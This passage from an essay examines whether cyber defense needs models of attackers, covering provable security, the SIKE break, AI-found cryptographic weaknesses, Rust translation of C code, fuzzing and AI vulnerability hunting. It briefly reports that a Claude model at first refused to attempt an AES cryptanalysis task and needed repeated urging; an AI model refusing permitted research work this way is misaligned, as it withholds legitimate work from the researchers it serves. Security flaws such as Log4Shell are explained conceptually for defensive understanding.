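Richard Lipton, also a theorist, thought they had made some serious points. In *Breaking provably secure systems* (2010), on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, he recalls a colleague who wanted to prove that an operating system had no leaks. Lipton showed him that the formula he planned to prove was true of every function, so proving it would not show that the system was free of leaks. The colleague wasn't embarrassed and said they would have to find another formula.

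Bleichenbacher's attack gives each side some support. Engineers could have avoided it by requiring a proof against chosen ciphertexts, but a proof against a weaker attacker would have given them false confidence. A better understanding of attackers' minds would not solve any of the problems that Koblitz and Menezes raise, since those problems concern mathematics, protocols and hardware.

Published security proofs can also be wrong. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks on which researchers tested five AI models. The models broke 65% to 86% of the schemes with known practical breaks. They also found an error in the published proof that KINDI, an encryption scheme, resists chosen-ciphertext attacks.

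### When the hard problem is easy

A correct reduction gives little assurance if the problem it relies on turns out to be easy. This happened to SIKE, a candidate in the contest that the US standards agency NIST runs to choose encryption that can resist quantum computers. SIKE was based on SIDH, a 2011 method that uses *isogenies*, which are maps between certain curves. Each side keeps an isogeny secret and publishes the curve it leads to and where it sends a few points.

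SIKE advanced to the contest's fourth round on 5 July 2022. Later that month, Castryck and Decru recovered a key for its smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core (*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*). They later wrote that the best general attack until then took about p^(1/4) steps. For a 434-bit *p*, that is roughly 2¹⁰⁸ steps. Breaking the largest version took less than 21 hours, according to Onuki (2022) in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*.

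According to Onuki, finding a secret isogeny from the two curves alone was still hard, but it was no longer hard with the help of the published points. The designers had always assumed that attackers could see those points, so their attacker model was right, but they wrongly believed that the points would not help. David Jao, one of SIDH's inventors, called the attack "legitimate, and very impressive" in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Jao, 2022). He mentioned a change that might block it but warned that attacks only get better.

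The attack relied on a theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani. Someone who knew more geometry might have found it sooner, but knowing more about spies or criminals would not have helped.

### Codebreaking by AI

AI models have recently begun to find mathematical failures of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. HAWK relies on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model worked for about 60 hours and found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. This reduced the number of operations needed to break a small version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

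Larger versions of HAWK were still infeasible to break, but the scheme would have needed keys twice as long to restore its security. Its designers withdrew it from NIST's contest the next day because longer keys would have eliminated its advantage over competitors, according to Chip.pl's *Eksperci byli w błędzie przez dwa lata* (2026).

Mythos also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, which has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still impractical because the attacker would need to have 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted. The model at first refused to try, on the grounds that AES was the most-studied cipher of its kind, and a researcher had to urge it repeatedly. It seems to have treated people's past failures as evidence of how hard the mathematical problem was. A system without information about people might have tried with less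 urging, but it might also have spent more time on problems it could not solve.

These models learned from human writing, so their success doesn't show that a mind-free system could do the same. But the steps Anthropic describes were literature review, mathematics and computer experiments, none of which involved guessing anyone's beliefs. The HAWK attack is easy to confirm because it runs from start to finish, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident in the AES result.

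A result from November 2026 concerns ML-KEM, which is already in use and is NIST's main standard for agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM uses lattices with extra algebraic structure to make it faster. The cryptography company PQShield (2026) evaluated ML-KEM and concluded that attacks using this structure did no better than general ones. On his cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein disputed how much such arguments establish.

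Unreleased Claude models then found a quantum attack that does exploit the structure. For some lattice problems, the number of steps grows roughly as n^(log n), where *n* is the size of each structured part. This is much slower than cryptographers had expected, though still faster than any polynomial. If the formula had no hidden constants, it would give 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps for ML-KEM, where *n* is 256. But the attack would actually take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are impractical. Definitions about what happens as *n* grows can therefore be a poor guide to the security of a system of fixed size.

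The group expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether improvements will threaten real systems. It recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them, and systems in which engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme. Designers who follow this advice plan for their own assumptions to be wrong, as well as for the worst an attacker could choose to do. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards and wants organizations to adopt them faster.

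US agencies said in December that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the statement referred to Anthropic's work. The National Security Agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. That warning is about adversaries' behavior, but a designer who assumes a Dolev-Yao attacker already expects someone to record everything.

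The assumption that no attacker can solve a problem is a judgment about how hard capable people and machines have tried to solve it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that the only thing that would make people trust cryptography more is having the best AI models try to break it.

### Secrets that people choose

The indistinguishability game begins with a referee who picks a key at random, but people don't pick passwords at random. *The science of guessing* (Bonneau, 2012) analyzed the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo! users, the largest collection studied until then. Ten guesses were enough for about 1% of the passwords, according to the University of Cambridge, where Bonneau did the work.

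If a hospital's 5,000 employees choose passwords like Yahoo!'s users, an attacker who tries the ten most common passwords on every account will get into about 50 of them. A random secret that was equally easy to guess would have only 1,000 possible values, or about 10 bits. Against a random 128-bit key, ten guesses succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁸. The cipher's security proof is still valid for random keys, but it doesn't apply to a key computed from "password".

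Cryptographers can adapt the proof by including the guesses in it. Let p₁ be the share of users with the most common password, p₂ the share with the next most common, and so on. If the server allows *q* guesses per account, the best that a password protocol can promise is that the attacker's chance of getting in is at most

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_q + a negligible amount.

The first part of this limit comes from data about people, and no amount of mathematics can reduce it.

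However, the data can be quite crude. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *The science of password guessing* (2012), Bonneau explains that Yahoo! scrambled each password with a secret key and then destroyed the key. He saw only how many users shared each password, which was all he needed to measure guessing difficulty. Like the jeweller's burglary records, these counts are a behavior model that a mind-free system could probably use. The system could even refuse any password that too many people already have, without learning what the password is.

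But the table describes what people chose under the old rules. If the hospital starts to require a digit, many nurses may just add a 1 to the end, and no one could predict that from the table. The hospital would need either someone who understands how people respond to such rules or new data collected after the change.

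## Whether removing whole classes of flaws works against any attacker

A new programming language can make some programmers' mistakes impossible, though it can't change how people choose passwords. The largest effort of this kind aims at *memory safety*, which means that a program cannot read or write memory it has no right to access. People who think defense doesn't require modeling minds can cite this effort as a case where engineers removed a whole class of flaws at once, regardless of who might have exploited them.

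### A password that is too long

Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, gives a short example in C, the language of much older software. Wallach manages DARPA's program for replacing such code. His example checks a password in four steps:

1. Set aside eight bytes for the typed password, and set a flag to 0.
2. Copy whatever the user typed into the eight bytes.
3. If it matches the real password, set the flag to 1.
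4. If the flag is not 0, let the user in.

Step 2, like the hospital's unrepaired server, doesn't check the length. If the flag comes right after the eight bytes in memory, the ninth letter of a long guess overwrites it. The guess is wrong, so step 3 does nothing. But the flag is no longer 0, so step 4 lets the attacker in.

Rust is a newer language that is about as fast as C. In a Rust version of the example, the password goes into a string that grows to fit the text. A programmer could still set aside exactly eight bytes, but the program would check the length while running and stop instead of writing past the end.

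Other memory flaws involve using memory at the wrong time. Suppose a program frees the memory that held one patient's record, stores another patient's record there, and then reads the old address again. This is a *use-after-free*, and Rust's compiler rejects programs that could do it. Every value in Rust has one *owner*, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can *borrow* the value, but no borrow may outlast the owner. While one part is changing a value, no other part may read or change it.

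Programmers can mark code as `unsafe` when it has to do something the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware or calling old C code. They are then responsible for its safety.

Within safe Rust this is a worst-case defense, because no input gets around the length check, however clever the attacker. Earlier defenses mostly made exploits harder. For example, a compiler can put a secret value after the eight bytes and have the program check whether it has changed, but an attacker who can read the secret can write it back. In Rust, an attacker may still crash the program by sending an input that fails the check. Wallach traces an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 to a Rust program that stopped when it found no value where it expected one.

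### Android's record

Google began to favor memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019, when memory safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities (Google, 2024). The share stayed above 70%, a typical level for the industry, until 2021. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

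Android contains about five million lines of Rust, of which about 4% are in unsafe blocks. Google has found one memory safety flaw in this code, a buffer overflow in an unsafe part, and fixed it before release. That makes 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in Android's C and C++. This comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code. But even if twenty more remain undiscovered, the density would be 21 / 5 = 4.2 per million lines, about 240 times lower than in C and C++.

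### Why old code gets safer

Most of Android's code is still in unsafe languages. Google left most of it alone and concentrated on writing new features in safe languages, because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so the total falls once programmers stop adding new ones.

If flaws last λ years on average and disappear at a constant rate, the number left after *t* years is

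N(t) = N(0) × e^(−t/λ).

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured these lifetimes in 11 open-source projects. The average was about four years, ranging from about two years for the browser Chromium to about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*. The table shows what would happen to a program that starts with 1,000 memory safety flaws and gains no more.

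| Average lifetime | Flaws left after 5 years | Flaws left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Chromium) | 82 | 7 |
| 4 years (all projects) | 287 | 82 |
| 7 years (OpenSSL) | 490 | 240 |

Cybersecurity Dive quotes Google's conclusion that the returns from rewriting code diminish as the code gets older. That is reasonable guidance for reducing the number of flaws, but an adaptive attacker needs only one and may look for it in the old code. The measured lifetimes also leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, some of which may be much older. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* reports that the average age of the vulnerabilities people fix is rising. Writing only the new code safely therefore lowers the odds of an attack, but a worst-case defense would require replacing the old code too.

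### Translating the old code

Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. His program, TRACTOR, has paid six teams since June 2025 to automate the work. The goal, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, is to match the quality of code that a skilled Rust programmer would write. Wallach said it was too early to tell which team was ahead.

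Intel's team has since published some results in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026). Their tool uses a language model to translate one function or data structure at a time, while ordinary software selects the model's input and controls where its output goes. The team tried two models on 80 test programs of 150 to 3,000 lines. With feedback from tests, one model's translations passed every test for 75 of the programs and the other's for 70.

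They also translated a much larger program, a command-line tool built on the library libgit2, without using its tests. The tool divided the program's roughly 112,000 lines of C into about 4,600 pieces, which cost 55 cents each to translate, or roughly $2,500 in total. The translation compiled and contained no unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately. One line compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents. The model had also left some file functions as empty stubs, which the compiler accepts. It took eight hours of a person's time and another $6.50 of AI use to get the official benchmark running without crashes. Rust's guarantees held throughout, but they don't ensure that a program does what it is supposed to do.

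Other kinds of software may be harder. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) developed a separate method for interpreters, which are programs that run other programs, because nobody had shown that existing methods could handle large interpreters.

The most ambitious plan, the Institute for Progress's *The Great Refactor* (2025), calls for a nonprofit to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030 for $100 million, or a dollar a line. The nonprofit would start with widely used libraries that have few maintainers. The budget is far above the cost of Intel's translation, but it also covers code review by security experts and help for users switching over. The Institute for Progress thinks human review already takes longer than translation.

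*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large port that is already in use. Sumner moved Bun, which runs JavaScript, to Rust from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model. Up to 64 copies worked at once and translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. This would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

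Willison (2026), an independent programmer, inspected the files of Anthropic's coding tool and found signs that it already included the Rust version of Bun. But Sumner's aim was to stop crashes and memory leaks, so his account doesn't show how well the new version resists attackers. About 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries that he didn't translate.

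### Whether the new program does what the old one did

A translation should behave like the old program except where the old program misuses memory. If *D* is the set of inputs that the old program handles without such errors, translators want

new(x) = old(x) for every *x* in *D*.

For any other input, such as the nine-letter password, the translator has no correct behavior to copy and has to choose a safe one.

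Translators mostly check this with tests. Intel's tool can replace C functions with Rust ones a few at a time and run the project's tests on the mixture. When a project has too few tests, an AI agent writes more. On 68 small libraries, the agent's tests covered an average of 88% of the branches, the points where a program can go one way or another. Bun's tests make more than a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so Sumner could run them on both versions.

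He also had two AI reviewers check every change. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and he told them to assume the change was wrong. One found code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. Withholding the reasoning helps keep the audit independent, as Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, but the author and reviewers were copies of the same model and may have missed the same errors.

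A proof would cover every input in *D*, as seL4's proofs do for its specification. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* reports that another TRACTOR team is working on a tool to formally verify that translated code behaves like the original.

The usual objection to rewriting software is that old code contains lessons nobody wrote down. A strange-looking check may be there because of an attack ten years ago, and if no test covers it, a translator can lose it without anyone noticing. Sumner writes that rewrites have historically been a terrible idea, and his own port from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, the old code ignored a stray byte at the end of certain texts, but the Rust function that replaced it crashed on them. In another, the Zig code updated a list inside a check. Zig always runs such checks, but Rust leaves its equivalent out of release versions, so those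 versions stopped updating the list.

Wallach sees a deeper difficulty, which is that for many old programs the code is the only specification. If nobody knows which behaviors are intentional, it is safest to copy all of them. A mind-free system could do this well, because it can preserve a check without knowing which attacker prompted it, but it would also preserve the mistakes.

### Flaws that a safe language allows

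Log4j is a logging library that many programs use, written in Java, a memory-safe language. In 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in it that became known as Log4Shell. If a log message contained an address in a special format, Log4j could contact that address, download code from it and run it. An attacker could type such an address into the username box on the hospital's login page. When the server logged the failed login, it would run the attacker's code.

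Log4j's developers meant it to look up certain information while writing a log, and they overlooked that outsiders can control part of what goes into one. The flaw involved no memory error, so a perfect Rust translation would have had it too. According to the Institute for Progress, the flaw let China, Iran and ransomware groups compromise critical systems around the world.

Wallach also expects timing attacks such as Spectre and injection attacks to remain after the move to Rust. In an injection attack, a program treats an outsider's data as a command, as Verdi's server did with a line break in a record's name. Engineers can also remove some of these flaws as a class. Google built protection into the tools that programmers use and reports great success against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in someone else's browser.

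Authorization flaws are harder to remove as a class. A server written in Rust can be memory-safe and still show every patient's record to every nurse. No compiler can determine which nurse should see which record, so someone at the hospital has to decide and write it down.

### Whether attackers turned to other flaws

The Institute for Progress expects attackers to shift to other methods, particularly social engineering, as memory safety flaws become rarer. That is plausible for an adaptive attacker, but good measurements are hard to find.

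By a rough estimate, Android's flaws other than memory safety ones seem to have increased no faster than its code from 2019 to 2024. If the 223 memory safety flaws in 2019 were 76% of the total, there were about 70 others. For 2024, Google projected 36 memory safety flaws, or 24% of the total, which implies about 114 others, an increase of about 60%. In a simulation that Google based on numbers similar to Android's, the codebase doubles every six years, which means it grows by about 80% in five. These counts include only reported flaws, though, and attackers may have changed which flaws they use without changing how many exist.

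Even if attackers switch to other methods, removing memory safety flaws can leave them with worse options. Google finds that these flaws tend to be more severe than others and easier to reach remotely. Removing them helps much less if the attacker's next-best option is to deceive a nurse by phone, which may cost almost nothing.

### Choosing which flaws to remove

Preventing memory-safety flaws doesn't require a model of the attacker, because the compiler applies the same rules to a hospital's server and a video game. But the decision to spend years on these flaws rested partly on past records. The US cybersecurity agency CISA attributes two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe languages to memory-safety flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That figure mostly describes programmers' mistakes. Google adds that attackers are more likely to exploit these flaws than others, which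 is a crude model of attacker behavior.

Knowledge of attackers also guides more detailed choices. The Institute for Progress estimates that its plan would save about $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million each. In 2026, Google added Rust code to the Pixel 10's modem to handle the messages that match website names to addresses. Google had seen growing interest in modems from attackers and researchers, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*.

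An engineer without these records could still have found reasons to start with memory safety. If an attacker can overwrite any part of a program's memory, the program's other protections, including its password check, are unreliable. Wallach would give priority to parsers, the code that interprets incoming data, because they are the first part of a program that outsiders can reach. Both reasons require only a capability model. But neither helps the hospital decide how to divide its spending between safer code and training for nurses, because that depends on how often attackers use each route.

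That estimate matters less if safe code also takes less work to produce. Vander Stoep reports that Android's Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than its C++ changes, and that engineers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These figures come from one company that has invested heavily in Rust, and the two languages may not be used for equally difficult work. If other companies see similar results, they could justify using Rust for new code without estimating the risk of an attack, but they would still need such an estimate to decide which old code to translate.

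## Whether vulnerabilities can be found without imagining an attacker

Old code that nobody translates will still contain flaws, and defenders want to find them before attackers do. A program that makes random changes to its input can find thousands of security problems without any model of an attacker. Schneier, however, believes that people who don't look at the world as an attacker does would never notice most security problems.

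### How a fuzzer works

*Fuzzing* means running a program on very many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, attribute its popularity to its simplicity, the ease of deploying it and its record of finding real vulnerabilities. Many fuzzers are *coverage-guided*, which means that they record which parts of the program each input reaches. They repeat four steps:

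1. Pick an input from a collection and change it at random.
2. Run the program on the changed input.
3. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the collection.
4. If a checker detected an error, report the input.

Suppose the hospital's server ignores any message that doesn't begin with a certain four-byte sequence, and checks the sequence one byte at a time. A random message has a 1 in 256⁴ chance, or about 1 in 4.3 billion, of beginning with the right sequence. But a message with the right first byte makes the server run the code that checks the second byte, so the fuzzer keeps that message and builds on it. If it tried every value of each byte, it would need at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 runs. An attacker who times a device's responses can find a secret one byte at a time in the same way. Böhme and Cadar (2020), in *Fuzzing*, write that this feedback lets a fuzzer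 gradually reach deeper into the code.

None of these steps refers to a person. The fuzzer searches possible inputs, as worst-case defense requires, but it tries only a tiny fraction of them, so it can find flaws but can't prove that a program has none.

### The checker stands in for the attacker's goal

The simplest checker looks for crashes, but many memory errors don't cause one. A message that is one byte too long may change a neighboring value while the server keeps running. Engineers therefore add *sanitizers*, extra checks inside the program that report an error as soon as it does something like reading outside its memory. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) separates the fuzzer, which generates and runs the inputs, from the analysis that recognizes when a run has exposed a vulnerability.

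A fuzzer finds only the flaws that trigger one of its checkers. If a hospital's server shows every patient's record to every nurse, a thief can succeed just by viewing someone else's record. But the server doesn't crash or misuse memory, so a fuzzer with only a memory checker would not report the flaw, however long it ran. Such a fuzzer would also miss the flaw in Log4j.

An engineer could add a checker that logs in as a nurse from one ward and reports any run that returns a record from another ward. The fuzzer might then find the flaw quickly, but such a checker is in effect part of a specification. Memory errors are easier to check for because the same checker works for almost any program. Both checkers define what must not happen, without reference to why anyone would want to cause it.

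### Why each new flaw costs more

Google runs OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source software. Five months after launch, it was processing 10 trillion inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities, according to Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) in *OSS-Fuzz*. By May 2025, it had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page.

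These totals required enormous numbers of runs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied almost three hundred open-source programs and found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities. In a fixed amount of time, however, each additional vulnerability might require doubling the machines again. Finding new flaws therefore takes much more computing power than rediscovering known ones.

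Some flaws are much harder to trigger than others. Suppose a program has five flaws and a fuzzer runs 1,000 random inputs a second on each machine.

| Chance that an input triggers the flaw | Average wait with one machine | Average wait with ten machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 100 million | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
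| 1 in a billion | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 1 in 10 billion | 116 days | 12 days |

In two days, one machine will probably find the first three flaws. Ten machines will find those three in a tenth of the time, but will probably find only one more by the end of the second day. If flaw *i* has probability pᵢ, the expected number of flaws found after *n* inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

When the probabilities spread over many orders of magnitude, as in the table, each tenfold increase in *n* adds about the same number of flaws.

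Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of adding machines by recording ordinary fuzzing runs and dividing the times, rather than by running thousands of machines. They assumed that machines share their discoveries without overhead. By this method, 512 machines would take under a minute to reproduce crashes that took one machine almost six hours. Real machines would spend some time coordinating, so finding new flaws probably takes more computing than they estimated.

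This favors defenders who fix what they find. In one of Böhme and Falk's hypothetical examples, Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five more and fixes them. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so Google found roughly 0.75 flaws per doubling. An attacker with the same fuzzer and five million machines, twice as many as Google, should then expect to find less than one new flaw in a month, and would need 250 million machines to find five. Böhme and Falk put the attacker's chance of finding one with five million machines at 15% or less, which seems too low given their own law.

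The defender in this example needs to model only the attacker's capability, by estimating how many machines the attacker can afford. But the calculation assumes the attacker uses the same fuzzer. An attacker with a different method might easily find flaws that the fuzzer would almost never reach.

### What AI has added

Before a fuzzer can test part of a program, someone has to write a *fuzz target*, a short piece of code that passes inputs to that part. SC Media reports that Google had language models write these targets for OSS-Fuzz. The targets covered more than 370,000 new lines of code and exposed 26 flaws that Google believed it could not have found otherwise.

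DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in the 2025 final. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and fixed 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Planting flaws let the organizers count the ones that every system missed, which is impossible with ordinary software. However, planted flaws may not resemble the ones that programmers leave by accident.

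DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, which its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows is the cost per successful result, such as a patch or a proof that a flaw exists. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing, including $82,000 on language models. These figures leave out the two years of work that went into building the systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had also found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux.

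General-purpose models have since found far more. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. The model was looking for memory corruption and had fuzzers available, and human researchers checked its findings (SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026)). In April the company started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

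### How many of the findings hold up

Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes how far its findings have progressed (Anthropic, 2026). The table gives the totals for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
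| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but they reviewed only a sixth of the total, and Anthropic hired them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without this check. Maintainers are also unlikely to fix some of the confirmed findings, for example because they fall outside a project's threat model. Reviewers don't need to know anything about attackers to establish that a program misuses its memory. But whether that error makes the program vulnerable depends on what an attacker can do, such as whether an outsider can supply the input that triggers it.

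*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is more skeptical. It reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 AI-generated reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities. Another six were of low severity, and nine were awaiting a verdict. The reports came from a newer Anthropic service that leaves checking to the maintainers, so they don't contradict the outside firms' results, but they suggest that the 94% may not apply to unreviewed findings.

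VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, although Anthropic reports a total of 629 patches. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the ledger's roughly 1,700 duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck seems to have misread them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. But both companies' figures show that models find flaws much faster than people fix them.

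### What this suggests about a mind-free system

Anthropic says that Claude "reasons about code much like a security researcher", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*. Claude reads the source code, traces how data moves and works out how the parts interact. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 also checked whether a flaw it had found occurred elsewhere in the same program. This works because programmers repeat their mistakes, so it uses a little knowledge of programmers but not of attackers.

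Some of these models' skill may depend on what they learned about people from human writing. For example, a function's name and comments show what its author meant it to do, and a model that understands this can notice when the code does something else. This could help explain why Anthropic's published findings include broken authorization and faulty checks of websites' certificates, which a memory checker would not catch. A mind-free system might find the same flaws if given a specification, but someone would have to write one for each program. Testing a model trained only on code without names or comments would help show how much of the skill depends on learning about people.

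Fuzzers are better evidence that defense can work without modeling adversaries, because they don't learn from human writing. In the AI Cyber Challenge, two of the top three teams combined language models with traditional methods such as fuzzing. The other, Theori, relied mostly on language models, and its leader said the system would still work without its other components (Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*). The competition therefore doesn't show how much the language models could have contributed if they had known nothing about people.

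Developers also give these systems threat models. Anthropic offers its partners a "threat model builder" that looks for likely targets in a program and directs the search toward them. The design software company Figma runs its security agents on one shared threat-model policy with 68 precedents, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. A capability model would be enough to choose many of these targets, as with Wallach's preference for parsers.

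### Which flaws to fix first

A hospital with hundreds of unpatched flaws can't fix them all today, because every update takes time to test and may break something. Most of them will probably never matter. Around 95,000 vulnerabilities were added to the public CVE catalogue between January and mid-November 2026, but only about 200 of them (0.2%) were on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). VulnCheck, which keeps its own list, counted two exploited vulnerabilities among the 442 credited to Anthropic.

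Knowing how attackers behave is valuable here, and defenders commonly learn this from two sources. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog lists flaws that attackers have used, which US federal agencies must fix by a deadline. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model based on past attacks and on facts about the flaw, such as its age, the product it affects and whether exploit code is public.

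The hospital could multiply this probability by the damage an attack would do. Suppose a flaw in a lobby display has a 20% chance of exploitation and would cost $50,000, while a flaw in the records server has a 1% chance and would cost $5 million. The expected losses are

0.20 × $50,000 = $10,000 and 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $50,000,

so the records server should come first. This is the sum over attacks that worst-case defense tries to avoid, with EPSS supplying a rough version of p(a).

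CISA's list and EPSS both model attackers' behavior without modeling their psychology, so a system that doesn't model minds could probably use them. It could also work out some of an attack's difficulty from engineering alone. For example, Java4Shell, a flaw in widely used Java software, is hard to exploit partly because attacks depend on the server having a particular kind of processor (Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026)).

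But these statistics describe past attacks, mostly ones that somebody noticed. A flaw joins CISA's list only after someone has exploited it, which is too late for the first victims. An attacker who knows that the hospital fixes only highly rated flaws can choose one with a low rating. The records also come largely from a time when turning a flaw into an exploit required skill. If AI makes that work easy, attackers may start using flaws that were previously not worth the effort.

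Defenders would have less need to predict attackers if they could install every patch immediately. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them, according to Help Net Security. A hospital that did this would depend less on EPSS to predict which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, but an update would be more likely to stop its equipment from working.

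### How much time defenders have

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Google found that a suspected Chinese espionage group had exploited a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which manages virtual computers, for more than two months before the fix. No ranking of published flaws could have helped during that time, because this flaw had not been published.

In other cases attackers act soon after publication. Attackers were already exploiting a flaw in some installations of OpenSSH, the remote login software, a week after Hackaday first covered it. CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix. Help Net Security reports that Google and its security company Mandiant found at least one operation that uses AI to turn a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. These cases made the news, so the average flaw may leave defenders more time. But a hospital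 that waits for evidence of attacks can have only days to act, or none.

Defenders usually take longer than that. By software industry convention, researchers allow 90 days before publishing a new flaw. Anthropic found that maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw reported by Mythos Preview, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Users then have to install the fix.

While a flaw remains unfixed, somebody else may find it. OpenSSH's developers say they have seen several cases where AI tools found a flaw and a different researcher later found it independently. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Böhme and Falk's results for fuzzers are consistent with such rediscoveries, since finding a known flaw again takes much less computing power than finding a new one. A long list of unfixed flaws is therefore dangerous even if the defender keeps it secret.

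### Who else can use the same system

A fuzzer works equally well for a hospital and for a criminal. An AI system built without models of minds might be worse at deceiving people, but it could still find flaws for whoever runs it. It may even be easier to misuse, because it would have little basis for judging whether a user owns the software or wants to break into it.

People can instead make that judgment by controlling access. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release and wrote in May 2026 that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes giving defenders the results of a later model's work without direct access to the model. Such controls also hinder defenders. When Anthropic announced that it might block suspicious requests to Opus 4.6,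 it warned that this would obstruct some legitimate research.

Access controls also work only while few people have such models, and Anthropic expected many companies to develop equally capable ones soon. Defenders' one remaining advantage would be that they can search their software before releasing it, when attackers have no copy. This doesn't protect the hospital's existing software, which attackers can already study. Each patch also shows them a flaw that remains in every copy nobody has updated.

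## How far defense can go when people are the way in

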